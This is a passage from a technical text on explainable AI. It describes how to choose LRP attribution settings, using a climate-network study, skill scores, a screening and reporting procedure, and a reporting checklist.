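Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2024) give a practical example of choosing according to how the explanation will be used in *Finding the right XAI method* (XAI means explainable AI). They trained two networks on simulated maps of yearly temperature from 1920 to 2080 to predict which decade a map comes from. Researchers use heatmaps of such predictions to learn which regions show the signal of climate change, so a poor explanation could lead to a wrong scientific conclusion.

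The first network consists only of fully connected layers, and the second has one convolutional layer. The researchers scored several methods, including LRP-0 and LRP with alpha = 1, on robustness, faithfulness, complexity, localization and response to randomization. For the convolutional network, they added an LRP composite. They converted each result into a skill score, which is 0 for a random heatmap and 1 for a perfect result. For a measure whose perfect value is 1, it is

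$$S = \frac{q - q_{\text{random}}}{1 - q_{\text{random}}}$$

where *q* is the method's result. If a method scores 0.6 and a random heatmap 0.2, the skill is 0.5. This puts the measures on a common footing, although a skill of 0.5 in faithfulness is not necessarily worth as much as 0.5 in robustness.

Their procedure is to decide which properties the task requires, score the methods on those properties, and choose by the scores or ranks. For this task, they wanted explanations that are robust to differences between simulation runs, are concise without losing faithfulness, and change when the network's weights are randomized. They gave little weight to localization because nobody could be sure which region the network should use. They also considered the random logit test less suitable than usual because neighbouring decades have similar temperatures, so similar heatmaps for them may be correct.

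LRP-0 was chosen for the fully connected network. It was among the most faithful methods, clearly more faithful than alpha = 1, and about as robust as the others. In the convolutional network, the composite was the most robust method but was less faithful than LRP-0 and the worst at localization.

This reverses the usual advice for image classifiers, where LRP-0 is the noisy baseline and composites locate objects best. Much of the difference is probably due to depth. Gradient noise grows with depth, and these networks are shallow, so LRP-0 has less noise for a composite to remove. The network also may not rely on the marked region, part of the North Atlantic, in which case a low localization score is weak evidence against an explanation.

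The example is also limited as a model for tuning because Bommer and colleagues compared fixed rules and did not vary gamma or epsilon. LRP-0 responded less strongly to random weights than other methods did. The procedure has no formula for deciding whether this weakness is acceptable, so they judged for themselves that it was, and recommended using a gradient-based method alongside LRP to compensate. They also point out a problem that none of their scores is designed to detect. LRP-0 gives zero relevance to any input that is zero, and they had shifted the data so that zero means an average temperature. The heatmaps therefore cannot show whether the network used the *absence* of warming in a region.

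### A working procedure

The following steps are a synthesis of the advice and results above. No study has tested them as a whole.

Before computing any quality measures, the user writes down who will read the heatmaps and what those readers need to learn from them. This determines which output to explain, such as a class score or the difference between two, and whether readers will use the size of the relevance scores, their order or only the top few. It also narrows the choice of measures to two or three. For example, a developer checking whether a horse classifier relies on copyright tags needs a measure of faithfulness at the level of image regions and has no use for one that rewards relevance on the horse.

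**Settings that fail the checks should be discarded.** Each check is strictly pass or fail. If the heatmaps will be used to compare classes, a setting fails when it produces nearly identical heatmaps for unrelated classes. For nearly any use, a setting fails if its heatmaps stay the same after the model's weights are severely randomized, or if they place much of their relevance on a background known to be uninformative.

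The user scores the remaining settings on the chosen measures, then removes any setting that another setting matches or beats on every measure and clearly beats on at least one. Differences smaller than the variation between samples of images count as ties. It is important to choose few measures, because adding measures can leave more settings to choose from. In the three-input network, four measures left five of the six gamma values, but if the user needs only infidelity and pixel flipping with a replacement value of 0, two remain, 0.25 and 0.5.

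**Compare the heatmaps that are left.** If they support the same conclusion, the choice between them matters little, and the user can take the one closest to a published preset. If they do not, the conclusion depends on the parameter, and the user should say so. The two finalists in the small network give:

| Gamma | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

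Both finalists give $x_1$ the most relevance. They differ on whether $x_2$ is more relevant than $x_3$, so a careful user would not claim that it is. Both also give $x_2$ positive relevance, but setting $x_2$ alone to 0 raises the output. Agreement between finalists therefore doesn't prove a conclusion, and the user should check any important one by changing the input directly.

**Report the choices.** Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attribution methods. They offer it as a suggestion to authors and reviewers, not as an agreed standard. It covers most of what a reader of an LRP study needs:

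| Checklist items | What they mean for LRP |
|---|---|
| Model and explained output | Whether the user canonized the network; class score, probability or difference |
| Features and display | Pixels, regions or tokens; channel pooling, colour scale and treatment of negative values |
| Reference point and perturbations | Pixel limits for the $z^B$-rule; replacement values and region sizes in the tests |
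| Path or sampling design | No path for LRP itself; selection of images for the tests |
| Mathematical properties | How far the total relevance departs from the explained score |
| Approximation and randomness | Number of repetitions and random seeds in the tests |
| Sanity checks | Results with random weights |
| Faithfulness and stability | At least one measure of each |
| Known failure modes | For example, loss of class differences in deep networks |

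None of the ten items covers the propagation rules, so two LRP studies can give the same answers to all ten and still use different values of gamma. An LRP study should also report the rule and parameter values for every layer, the exact formulas and the software version. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026) proposes a similar form for describing measures, on which users also state which property they prioritize when measures disagree, and why.

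The report should also give how many settings the user tried and the results of every measure they computed, including those that favoured another setting. Otherwise, readers cannot tell whether the user picked the measures on which the chosen gamma did well before or after seeing the results.
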